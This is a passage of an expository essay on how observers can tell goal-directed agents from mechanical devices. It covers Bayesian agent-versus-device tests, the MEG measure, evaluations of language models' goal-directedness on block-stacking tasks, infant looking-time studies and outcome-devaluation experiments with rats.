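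A penalty for computing time makes little difference. To find the rewarded action, a greedy planner might run the observed policy once for each available action. In the grid world, this takes four times the computation, adding two bits if the penalty is the logarithm of the running time. Armstrong and Mindermann remove even this extra penalty by letting the planner inspect the reward function's program. If that program has the tailored form, the planner skips the search and runs the policy contained in the program.

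Measuring the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because in each degenerate pair one of the two is trivial. Requiring them to be about equally complex doesn't help either, since an observer can use one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible description of a person is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, though they have only informal arguments for this. A sensible description must account for the details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. And after thousands of years of trying, no one has a simple procedure for extracting a person's goals from their behaviour.

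These are good reasons to think that the sensible description is complicated, but they don't show that the alternatives are simpler. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might represent aims and plan how to achieve them. In that case, the sensible pair could be the simplest of all. Similarly, someone could describe the universe by a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, but the complexity of the real laws of physics doesn't show that the list is shorter.

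This objection doesn't affect the proved part of the argument, but that part shows only that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest. A few bits can matter a good deal in a Bayesian comparison. If the sensible pair is the simplest and a degenerate one is ten bits longer, a prior that halves with each extra bit favours the sensible pair by about a thousand to one.

### The same 48 bits

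In the grid world, a device assigns one of four actions to each of 24 contexts. Specifying each action takes 2 bits, so the whole table takes 48 bits.

The corresponding tailored goal is "score 1 for each move in the following table and 0 for any other", followed by the table. Describing it takes the same 48 bits plus a constant, say 10 bits, for the opening phrase. If the device and the agent both make random errors at a single overall rate, they give every possible move the same probability, so each new move multiplies the weights of both hypotheses by the same factor. The device starts ahead by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, and stays ahead by that much whatever the triangle does. In a language where goals are the default and a bare rule needs the extra phrase, the tailored goal would stay ahead by the same margin.

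Behaviour changes the odds between "agent" and "device" only when some goal predicts the moves in fewer bits than the table does. Two 25-step paths illustrate this. In the first, the triangle runs in circles, as in the experiment by Orseau and colleagues. In the second, an invented path, it follows a one-cell-wide corridor that spirals inwards to the magenta balloon, going straight until it meets a wall and then turning right.

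Entries for contexts the triangle never encounters don't affect the fit. The circles use four entries, or 8 bits, and the spiral uses eight, or 16 bits. The unknown error rate adds log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, to each hypothesis that fits perfectly. The table gives the total negative log probability of each path in bits, counting only perfect fits, with one exception. For the balloons on the circles, no goal fits well, so the table uses the paper's own score converted into bits.

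| Description | Circles | Spiral corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Device with a table of reactions | 12.7 | 20.7 |
| Agent with a tailored goal | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| Agent seeking one of four balloons | 54.1 | 6.7 |

The device leads the tailored goal by 10 bits on both paths. But on the spiral, the magenta goal leads the device by 14 bits, or about 16,000 to 1, because specifying the balloon takes 2 bits, while the device's table takes 16. A device could easily make the same moves, and a language with a short phrase for "turn right at walls" would reduce the device's 16 bits and might reverse the result.

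If the balloon goal and one table kept predicting the same moves, a longer record would raise the odds in the agent's favour only up to a limit. Once the triangle had met all 24 contexts often enough to establish its reactions, the table's full 48 bits would count against the device and the goal's 2 bits against the agent. The odds would then level off at 2^46 to 1, or about 70 trillion to 1, and would come entirely from the priors.

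The comparison is fair only if both sides treat errors the same way. With the device formula that Orseau and colleagues used, the circles take 26.1 bits instead of 12.7, and the tailored goal would be favoured by about 10 to 1 even with its extra ten bits. The triangle would then count as an agent only because the agent formula has a single error rate.

### What the test can still do

McGregor and colleagues describe their result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". It challenges the expectation that agents behave in some special way that would let an observer detect them, and they cite the Bayesian test as an approach that must now overcome this challenge. In the companion paper with the proofs, they go further and question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour even in principle.

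The objection does not defeat the test, which only needs the agent and device mixtures to give different probabilities to the same behaviour, even if either an agent or a device could produce it. A fair die and a die that lands on six half the time can both produce any sequence of throws, yet three sixes in a row favour the loaded die by 27 to 1. Two mixtures can likewise contain hypotheses for the same policies but weight them differently. A mixture of balloon-seeking agents puts much of its weight on short routes to balloons, while a mixture of devices puts much of its weight on repeated reactions to the same context.

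Orseau and colleagues could accept the theorem without changing their method. They hold that every physical system can be described both as an agent and as a device, and ask only how much sense each description makes. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't rank the attributions it permits. They suspect that it would rarely, if ever, be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by a belief that it must act exactly as it does or fail. Prior weights based on description length are one way to rank the attributions.

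This reply keeps the calculation usable but weakens the verdict. The verdict now means that a goal to which the observer gave reasonable weight predicted the moves better than the available rules did. It no longer shows that the behaviour has a feature that mechanisms lack. More evidence often brings observers with different priors closer together, but behavioural evidence can't do this for a table and the tailored goal made from it, because both always predict the same moves. Moving the triangle to a new maze may distinguish both from the magenta goal, but it would not distinguish them from each other.

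The reply also requires the observer to fix the planner in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann make the reason clear with the formula

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p),

where π is the policy, R the reward function and p the planner. Without a prior over planners, P(p), the probability of the behaviour given a goal is undefined. Orseau and colleagues supply one by assuming that an agent takes a best action apart from random errors. (Real systems also make errors that aren't random, which is a practical modelling problem of its own.) If they put all the weight on indifferent planners instead, every goal would make the behaviour equally probable, and the posterior over goals would be the same as the prior.

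People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, even though the theorem applies to human observers too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation, and call these *normative assumptions*. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) likewise argues that an observer needs some commitment that does not come from the behaviour to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones. In the grid world, one such commitment is to count reaching a balloon as a possible goal but not "keep going round this block".

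## Measuring how goal-directed an imperfect system is

An average chess player facing a grandmaster wants to win but will almost certainly lose. Orseau and colleagues model an agent's mistakes with only an error rate ε, which makes every wrong move equally likely. But weak chess players repeatedly miss the same kinds of threat, and some of their worst moves would be good if the position were as they believe it to be.

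Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player has 30 legal moves, finds the best one half the time and otherwise picks one of two tempting alternatives with equal probability. An ε-greedy model with ε = 0.5 spreads the other half over 29 moves, so it gives each tempting move a probability of 0.017 instead of 0.25. Its negative log likelihood averages 2.38 per move, compared with 3.40 for random guessing and 1.04 for a model that uses the player's true move probabilities. Over 40 moves, using the ε-greedy model instead of the true probabilities lowers the log likelihood of the "agent" hypothesis by about 53, more than any margin in the grid-world experiments.

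False beliefs cause longer runs of errors. A triangle that believes a blocked corridor is open may walk ten cells into it and ten cells back. The ε-greedy model counts the ten moves in as ten separate mistakes, though one false belief explains them all. People readily use such explanations. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes an experiment in which people explained someone's choice of where to eat. They rated preferences and false beliefs above inconsistency over time as explanations, and a model that allowed for all of these matched people's judgements on the three most likely kinds of explanation.

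### When the error model is wrong

Most research on wrong error models comes from inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers worry that the observer will infer the wrong goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that some error in these models is unavoidable, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions in cognitive science. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, but behavioural scientists have evidence against both assumptions.

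The earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares the standard error models by how far behaviour can depart from them before the inferred utility function becomes unreliable. Assuming perfect optimality allows no departure. *Boltzmann rationality*, a common name for the exponential rule that Ramachandran and Amir used, allows many kinds. But under all the standard models, the inference becomes unreliable if the observer is wrong about how actions change the world or how heavily the system discounts the future.

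In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with known biases and tried to recover their goals. One set of small environments had 64 possible reward settings, so an observer who ignored the behaviour would have a loss of ln 64, or 4.16. An observer who treated a biased person as rational but noisy could have an even higher loss. In one of their grid worlds, a person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the smaller of two rewards and heads for it. An observer who assumes that this person is rational but noisy infers that the smaller reward must be worth nearly as much as the larger.

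The same bias can make a driver's goals easier to infer if the observer models it correctly. Chan and colleagues also simulated drivers with four possible reward settings. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved alike under all four, so the observer's loss was 1.383, almost exactly what it would be if the observer knew nothing (ln 4 = 1.386). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the loss fell to 0.690, as if the observer had ruled out two of the four settings. Often the observer needed to know only the type of bias, not its exact strength.

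*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of human behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions. The paper also proves that under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the average error in the model. The condition roughly requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it never becomes more attractive again as the reward rises further. Simple navigation problems can violate this condition.

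They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As Hong and colleagues moved their model from near-perfect play towards how people really played, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank smoothly. Small errors in a model therefore seem manageable in practice, but leaving out a large, systematic bias can make inference worse than useless.

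### The most random way to do equally well

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and colleagues, replaces the ε-greedy agent with a model that covers every level of skill. An observer starts with a utility function and a level of expected utility that some policy can attain. Usually many policies attain that level, and the observer picks the most random one, which has the highest *entropy*. Choosing this policy assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and how well it does. Repeating this for every attainable level gives a family of policies that runs from the worst possible, through random behaviour, to the best.

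The observer then finds the member of the family that best predicts the system's behaviour and subtracts the score of uniform guessing. The result is the system's *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG:

MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_t ( ln π′(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/A) ) ].

Here π is the system's own policy, π′ ranges over the family for the utility function U, a_t and s_t are the action and the state at step t, and A is the number of available actions.

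The paper's example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each with probability 1/2. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and moves left or right. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Every policy in the family is then Boltzmann-rational, and moves the mouse towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β). The *rationality parameter* β is 0 for random behaviour and increases with skill.

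Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The best match has β = ln 2, because 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, while the average for guessing is ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, β grows without limit, the prediction becomes certain and the score is 0.69.

A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0. Its behaviour is completely predictable, but the goal of getting cheese doesn't help predict it, and the best match in the family chooses left or right with equal probability.

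MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the measure. First, multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. This matters because utilities have no natural unit. With β fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the average log probability for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018. It would lower the average for the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing. Fitting β removes this dependence on scale, because doubling the utilities halves the best β.

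The multiplier can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

Second, the score ranges from 0, the score for random behaviour, to the sum of ln A over all the decisions. A system reaches the maximum if its policy is the only best one or the only worst one. The maximum is ln 2 for the mouse and 10 × ln 4, or 13.86, for ten moves in a maze with four directions. The score therefore measures the amount of evidence against random behaviour, and longer tasks can provide more of it.

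Third, a system scores 0 for any utility function that its decisions can't influence, because all policies then have the same expected utility. The most random of them is uniform guessing, which is also the baseline that the measure subtracts.

In a maze with many steps, an algorithm called soft value iteration produces the family of policies. It works backwards from the last step, as ordinary planning does, but makes better actions more probable instead of making the best one certain, so mistakes that lose more utility are rarer. To find the best β, the observer compares the utility the system gets with the utility the model would get, raising β if the system gets more and lowering it if the system gets less. The fit has only one peak as β varies, so this procedure can't get stuck at a false one.

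If the goal is unknown, the observer chooses which features of the world the goal might concern and takes the highest score over all utility functions of those features. If the only feature is whether the mouse gets the cheese, scale invariance leaves three utility functions to consider: the mouse wants the cheese, wants not to get it, or doesn't care.

Another theorem covers future goals. If a triangle can affect next week's events only through where it stands tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's position is at least as high as its score for next week's events. An observer therefore doesn't have to look far ahead to find signs of a goal. For the same reason, the observer can't tell from a high score for an outcome whether the system ultimately wants that outcome or is using it as a step towards something else.

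### Clumsy agents and easy goals on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the goal at the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent an extra square up. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

They scored each policy twice, once for the environment's reward and once for the best-fitting utility function over squares that a small neural network could find. In one experiment they varied the error rate of ε-greedy agents. In the other they scored optimal policies as they made the task easier by extending the goal to as many as four squares.

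| Policy | Environment's reward | Best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

As the goal covers more squares, the task gets easier and success becomes weaker evidence of a goal, so the score for the environment's reward roughly halves, though it rises slightly at the end. The second column hardly changes because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it well.

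In the first row, the search found a utility function that fits worse than the environment's own reward. That reward is also a function of the squares, so the search must have missed the best utility function. MacDermott and colleagues say that their algorithm guarantees only a lower bound.

Scores in both columns decrease as the agent makes more mistakes, as they should, but the first drop is surprisingly large. For the environment's reward, a perfect agent scores 37.8, while one that errs one time in ten scores 2.4. The most likely reason is that the agent's errors don't match the ones the soft model predicts. An ε-greedy agent steps off the cliff as readily as it makes any other mistake, whereas the soft model assigns very low probability to such harmful mistakes. It can account for the falls only with a low β, which makes its predictions nearly random everywhere else. The neural network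 can avoid this problem by learning a utility function that penalises falling less. MEG models people better than ε-greedy agents do, but it also assumes a particular pattern of errors, so it will give misleadingly low scores to systems that err differently.

### A degree instead of a verdict

MEG compares a goal with guessing, the comparison that the Bayesian test lacked for the random path in the grid world. But MEG has no device hypothesis, so it doesn't compare goals with reactive rules as the Bayesian test does. Ten moves along the straight corridor to the magenta balloon therefore get the maximum score of 13.86, although the rule "keep going right" predicts them just as well. A reliable thermostat also gets the maximum for keeping the temperature near its setting. MacDermott and colleagues would not count this as a mistake, because they think agency comes in degrees, but it means a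 high score is no evidence against a simple mechanism.

The Bayesian test averages over the possible goals, so each added goal reduces the weight given to the others. MEG instead uses only the highest-scoring goal, so adding goals can raise the score but never lower it.

If the observer has only recorded trials, an average over them replaces the expectation in the formula. With few trials, this estimate tends to be too high because β is fitted to the same trials, although MacDermott and colleagues call it unbiased. For example, a mouse that moves at random and happens to find the cheese in seven trials out of ten would score 0.08 instead of 0.

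Because MEG takes the maximum, it also doesn't penalize tailored goals, so every deterministic system would get the highest possible score if goals could be defined in terms of actions. MacDermott and colleagues prevent this by letting the observer exclude actions and define goals only in terms of, for instance, positions in a maze. They point out that scoring a language model for goals about its own text would reveal little for the same reason.

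This works well for the triangle running in circles. If goals can only assign a fixed value to each cell, no goal makes circling the only best behaviour, because stepping back and forth between the loop's two best neighbouring cells earns at least as much in the long run. The goal of staying on the loop's four cells still gets half the maximum score. Two of the four moves keep the triangle on the loop at each step, so each actual move gets a probability of 1/2, and the score over 25 moves is 25 × ln 2 = 17.3. If the observer's description of the state also includes the triangle's last move, a goal can reward going round clockwise, and the score rises to the maximum of 34.7.

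The observer's choice of variables therefore plays the same role as the prior in the Bayesian test. A choice that is too narrow causes the opposite problem, because a system pursuing something the observer didn't think to measure will get a low score. So MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and don't take a low score to mean that the system has no goal.

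### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and as part of that argument they test MEG on three awkward variations of the mouse example. In the first, the maze contains no cheese, and they argue that any mouse therefore counts as pursuing it. But under MEG's definition every mouse scores 0, because nothing the mouse does affects the utility.

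Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in this maze, so all behaviour is equally directed at the missing cheese. That is true, but the degree is zero, on a scale that still goes up to 0.69 for a choice between two moves. The main problem with the zero is that a hungry mouse that wrongly believes there is cheese and searches hard for it also scores 0, because MEG uses the best policies for the actual maze, not for the maze the mouse believes it is in.

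The second case replaces the mouse with a stone that can't move. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the zero-influence result may already cover this case. If staying put is the stone's only option, the maximum score is ln 1 = 0, so the problem doesn't arise.

The answer changes if the observer's causal model includes moves to the left and right, which it might, since someone could kick the stone towards the cheese. The stone then has three options and always stays where it is, which is as bad as possible for getting cheese. The worst policies in the family divide their probability equally between staying and going the wrong way, so the stone scores ln(1/2) − ln(1/3) = 0.41 for avoiding cheese. The theorem prevents the observer from attributing a desire for cheese to the stone only if the observer has first settled what the stone could have done.

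In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the theorem applies depends on how one formalises the situation. The theorem strictly requires that no causal path leads from the decision to the utility, and someone could draw such a path here because the mouse's move affects its route. However, the proof uses only one consequence of that condition, that all policies have the same expected utility. This also holds for the black hole, so the score is 0 however one draws the diagram. If the utility also depended on how soon the mouse fell in, its choices could affect the utility and the score could rightly rise above 0.

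### Scoring by sparse goals

Xu and Rivera propose measuring goal-directedness by the odds their classifier gives that a policy is optimal for some randomly drawn reward function. Like the Bayesian test, this measure averages over many goals, and like MEG, it uses random behaviour as the baseline, so odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln 100 = 4.6 on MEG's scale. Another version compares sparse reward functions with dense ones, on the assumption that a policy suited to a few scattered rewards has to look further ahead.

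The measure depends on its classifier having learned the right distinction, and the evidence that it has is weak. In the small ten-state environments, Xu and Rivera's classifiers couldn't reliably tell policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones.

Xu and Rivera also tried Taxi, a standard test environment in which the agent collects and delivers a passenger. They took policies trained on the real Taxi reward and, in each state where a policy stayed put, gave it a 50% chance of switching to an action that moved. This should make a policy less suited to its goal, but the classifier rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals. It had probably learned that optimal policies seldom stay put, which was also the most useful clue in the small environments. Xu and Rivera call the result surprising and these tests inconclusive.

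Their third experiment used LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from 2023. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems, computing the training signal from one random token of each text for some copies, ten tokens for others and all tokens for the rest. They then applied a classifier that took internal activations as input to models trained on a second set of problems, and it correctly ranked them from sparsest to densest training signal. This shows that sparse training leaves a detectable trace, but not that it makes a model pursue goals.

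### Trying and being able

Neither measure separates how hard a system tries from how good it is. Suppose the average chess player's utility is 1 for beating the grandmaster and 0 for anything else. The player hardly ever wins and random play practically never does, so the most random policy that does as well as the player is almost random play. That policy predicts the player's moves no better than guessing, so MEG is close to 0 even though the player is trying as hard as they can.

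Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a system with what it could have achieved if it had made full use of its own abilities. Their formula is

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_0]) / (E[R_c] − E[R_0]),

where R_π is the system's return on the task, R_0 is the return of random actions, and R_c is the best return available to a system with the same relevant capabilities. A score of 1 means that the system did as well as it could, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

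To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues break a task into parts and test the system on each part alone. One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and a system can measure them any number of times, with an error of about 10% per measurement. The researchers first ask a model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its error. They then simulate 10,000 towers built by a model that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. To use invented figures, if random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 18 cm and the model's actual towers 17 cm, the model's score would be 2/3.

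Three other tasks involve dividing all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, the model is told the blocks' heights and only has to name an arrangement. In the second, it also has to build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant text sometimes interrupts it. The third is the same, except that the model also has to measure the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues ran these tasks in March and April 2025 on eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which newer models have since replaced. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote in one run that it should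 probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower.

The scores differed from task performance. No model built the two towers perfectly when actions could go wrong, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at following a building plan in isolation but no better than the others at the whole task, so their scores were lower.

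Models getting worse as a conversation gets longer can't fully explain the shortfall. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they faced the whole task at once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

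The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in mostly the same order on how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence of a stable trait, though all of these tasks involve stacking blocks.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this measure could also handle the stone and the black hole. But a stone can do no better than random behaviour, so its score is 0/0, which is undefined. The chess player has the same problem if only wins count. If the return is instead the number of moves survived, a player who lasts as long as their skill allows scores 1, even if the grandmaster wins every game.

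The method also assumes that systems use their full ability on the small tasks. A model that took a single careless measurement in both the isolated test and the full task would appear to be bad at measuring but fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues argue that short tasks require less persistence, and that the gaps they found support this, but the measure would still miss a lack of effort that was equal across all tasks. A model can also fail the full task because it doesn't work out how to combine the parts. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that the models nearly always found the right approach, though on the two-tower tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

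The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish quickly, and a model that measures each block once may be pursuing those goals very well.

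## What changing the environment adds

When the triangle takes ten steps right along the straight corridor, it may be seeking the magenta balloon at the far end or following the rule "keep going right". The two descriptions have even odds under the formula Langosco and colleagues used, which has a single error rate on each side. Watching the triangle repeat the trip a hundred times would leave the odds even, because both descriptions predict every repetition equally well.

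An experimenter can break the tie by moving the balloon to the other end of the corridor, behind the triangle. The cell in front is still empty and the last move was to the right, so the device's context is the same. A device that has gone right ten times out of ten goes right again with probability 11/12. An agent that has taken the best action ten times out of ten also takes it again with probability 11/12, but the best action is now to go left. In both cases, each of the other three moves has probability 1/36. The triangle's next step therefore makes the odds 33 to 1 for "agent" if it goes left, or for "device" if it goes right.

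With the device formula that Orseau and colleagues used in their experiments, the odds start at 6.5 to 1 in favour of "agent". They rise to 83 to 1 if the triangle goes left, and change to about 4 to 1 in favour of "device" if it goes right.

### Choosing what to change

The balloons stayed where they were in those experiments. But the two mixtures give a probability for the next move after any record, so an observer can work out in advance how much a change to the maze is likely to reveal. If p(a) is the probability of move a under the true description and q(a) is its probability under the other one, the log-odds move towards the truth by an average of

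Σ_a p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) ).

The table gives this figure for one further move in the corridor, calculated from the formula with a single error rate. In the last row, the experimenter puts a wall in front of the triangle and opens a passage above it that leads to the balloon.

| Change | Agent's likely move | Device's likely move | Average gain if it is an agent | Average gain if it is a device |
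|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | right | right | 0 | 0 |
| Balloon moved behind the triangle | left | right | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Wall in front, passage above | up | no prediction | 1.0 | 1.3 |

A gain of 3.1 multiplies the odds by about 22, and a gain of 1.0 multiplies them by less than 3. The wall provides less evidence because it puts the device in a new context. Some tables of reactions contain "up" for that context and others don't, so nearly any move is compatible with a device. The best change alters what the agent should do without changing anything the device reacts to.

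The observer must therefore have some idea of what the device might react to. If the rival rule is "move towards anything magenta", moving the magenta balloon would not tell the two apart, because a triangle with that rule would turn round just as the seeker does. A better test would be to put a wall between the triangle and the balloon, with a detour that starts by leading away from the balloon. The seeker would take the detour, while the rule-follower would push against the wall.

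### Infants and the missing obstacle

Developmental psychologists have used changes of this kind to find out what infants expect a moving thing to do. Infants gradually lose interest in an event they keep seeing, and look for longer when something unexpected happens. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues repeatedly showed twelve-month-olds an animation of a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a large one. They then removed the obstacle and used two test events, one in which the small circle made the same jump with nothing in its way and another in which it went straight to the large circle.

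The infants looked longer at the usual jump. If they had learned only how the circle moves, the straight path should have surprised them more, since they had never seen it before. They seem to have expected the circle to take the most direct route available.

A control group had watched the same jumps with no obstacle from the start. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021), which reviews these studies, reports that when infants first see such pointless detours, they form no expectation about what the object will do next. So infants don't assume that every moving circle is heading towards a goal. That makes the experiment more relevant to telling agents from devices than the studies in which experimenters told adults that the dots were aliens with goals.

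Removing the obstacle is an imperfect test, though, because an infant who thought the circle followed the rule "go straight, and jump if something is in the way" would also expect the straight path. The experiment is good evidence that infants don't expect a fixed pattern of movement, but weaker evidence that they don't think the circle is just reacting to obstacles.

Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiment, which Gandhi and colleagues also describe, is closer to moving the balloon. Infants of five and nine months saw a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys were swapped, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, now for the bear, even though they had already seen that movement. They had apparently connected the reaching with the ball rather than its location.

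None of this requires infants to think about minds. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), which summarises similar findings with nine-month-olds, distinguishes two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its result, while "it wanted to be on the other side" adds a mental state. According to the paper, infants start with explanations by results and only later build explanations by mental states on top of them. McGregor and Chrisley's scientist, who predicts the blob's path from where it will end up, reasons in much the same way as these infants.

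Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) ran three experiments on whether infants need to see superficial signs of life, such as a thing starting to move by itself, before they attribute a goal to it. *Goal attribution without agency cues* concluded that early reasoning about goals is "principle-based" and not "cue-based". It argues that infants apply this reasoning to anything whose behaviour fits its principles, whether or not the thing resembles a person or an animal. The Bayesian test also doesn't use a list of telltale signs.

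Gandhi and colleagues' benchmark turns these experiments into a test for machines. A model watches eight trials in which a shape moves through a small grid world. The world then changes, and the model has to rate one continuation as more surprising than another. The surprising continuation usually looks more like the earlier trials, so a model that only extends familiar movements gets it wrong. In a version of the obstacle experiment, the barrier disappears or moves, and the shape takes either an efficient path or its old one. A control uses an inefficient path that lasts as long as the efficient one, so a model can't succeed just by rating longer clips as more surprising.

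Some of the tasks would be hard to pass with a simple rule about obstacles. In one, a green barrier surrounds an object, and the shape has to fetch a key and put it in a lock to reach the object. When the barrier is missing or doesn't block the object, the model should predict that the shape will ignore the key. In another, the shape's preferred object becomes inaccessible, and the model should no longer treat it as unexpected if the shape goes to the other one. The deep-learning models that Gandhi and colleagues tested in 2021 did not reason about these scenes as infants do.

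All these predictions assume that the moving thing knows about the change. A seeker that doesn't know the balloon has moved will keep going to the right, and the test will count this as evidence for a device. Infants seem to allow for such ignorance, at least in one study in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*. One rabbit opens the box that now holds a desired toy, and another opens the box where the toy used to be. Infants preferred to look at the rabbit that opened the new box when both rabbits knew where the toy was (58% to 42%), and at the one that opened the old box when both wrongly believed the toy was still there (57% to 43%).

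### Rats and spoiled food

A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing to get the food, or the sight of the lever may have come to trigger pressing. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson distinguished between these possibilities by changing the value of the food but not the lever. In these experiments, called *outcome devaluation*, a rat first learns to press for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, often by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, they return the lever, but pressing it no longer produces anything. The rat should press less if it was pressing to get the food, so if it presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit.

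The last stage must be run without food, because otherwise the rat could learn by trial and error that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and even a pure habit would fade. Without food, the rat can adjust only by combining two things it already knows: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now bad.

Devaluation is especially informative because it removes an agent's reason to press the lever but leaves the lever and cage unchanged, so a device should react as before. The experimenters also check that the rat no longer wants the food by offering it some and seeing whether it eats.

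Rats can pass this test. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats with an aversion to the food pressed much less than rats without one (p < 0.001). *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* used a gentler method, giving mice 45 minutes before the test to drink either the flavour they had been working for or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they usually earned. They drank similar amounts in both conditions, so they weren't pressing less just because they were fuller.

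Long training can remove this sensitivity. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, three groups of rats with extended training pressed about as much after devaluation as without it (p = 0.35, 0.85 and 0.66). These high p-values only weakly support a habit, since they would also be likely if devaluation had an effect too small for the experiment to detect. A Bayesian comparison would need predictions of how much the rats should press under each hypothesis, habit and goal-directed action.

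Habits can also be elaborate. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press one lever in response to one signal and another lever in response to another. Teaching some of the rats to dislike the pellets made no detectable difference while no pellets came (p > 0.40), and the rats still chose the right lever for each signal. In effect, they followed a table of reactions, like a device in the grid world. When the pellets came back, the rats that disliked them did press less (p < 0.001).

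So the same animal can look like an agent early in training and like a device later. It can also look like a device during a short test but like an agent over a period long enough for it to relearn. An observer has to say which behaviour they are judging, and over what period.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. The paper's contrasting example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. No object could stop the water better, but the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

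In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right to look for cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left.

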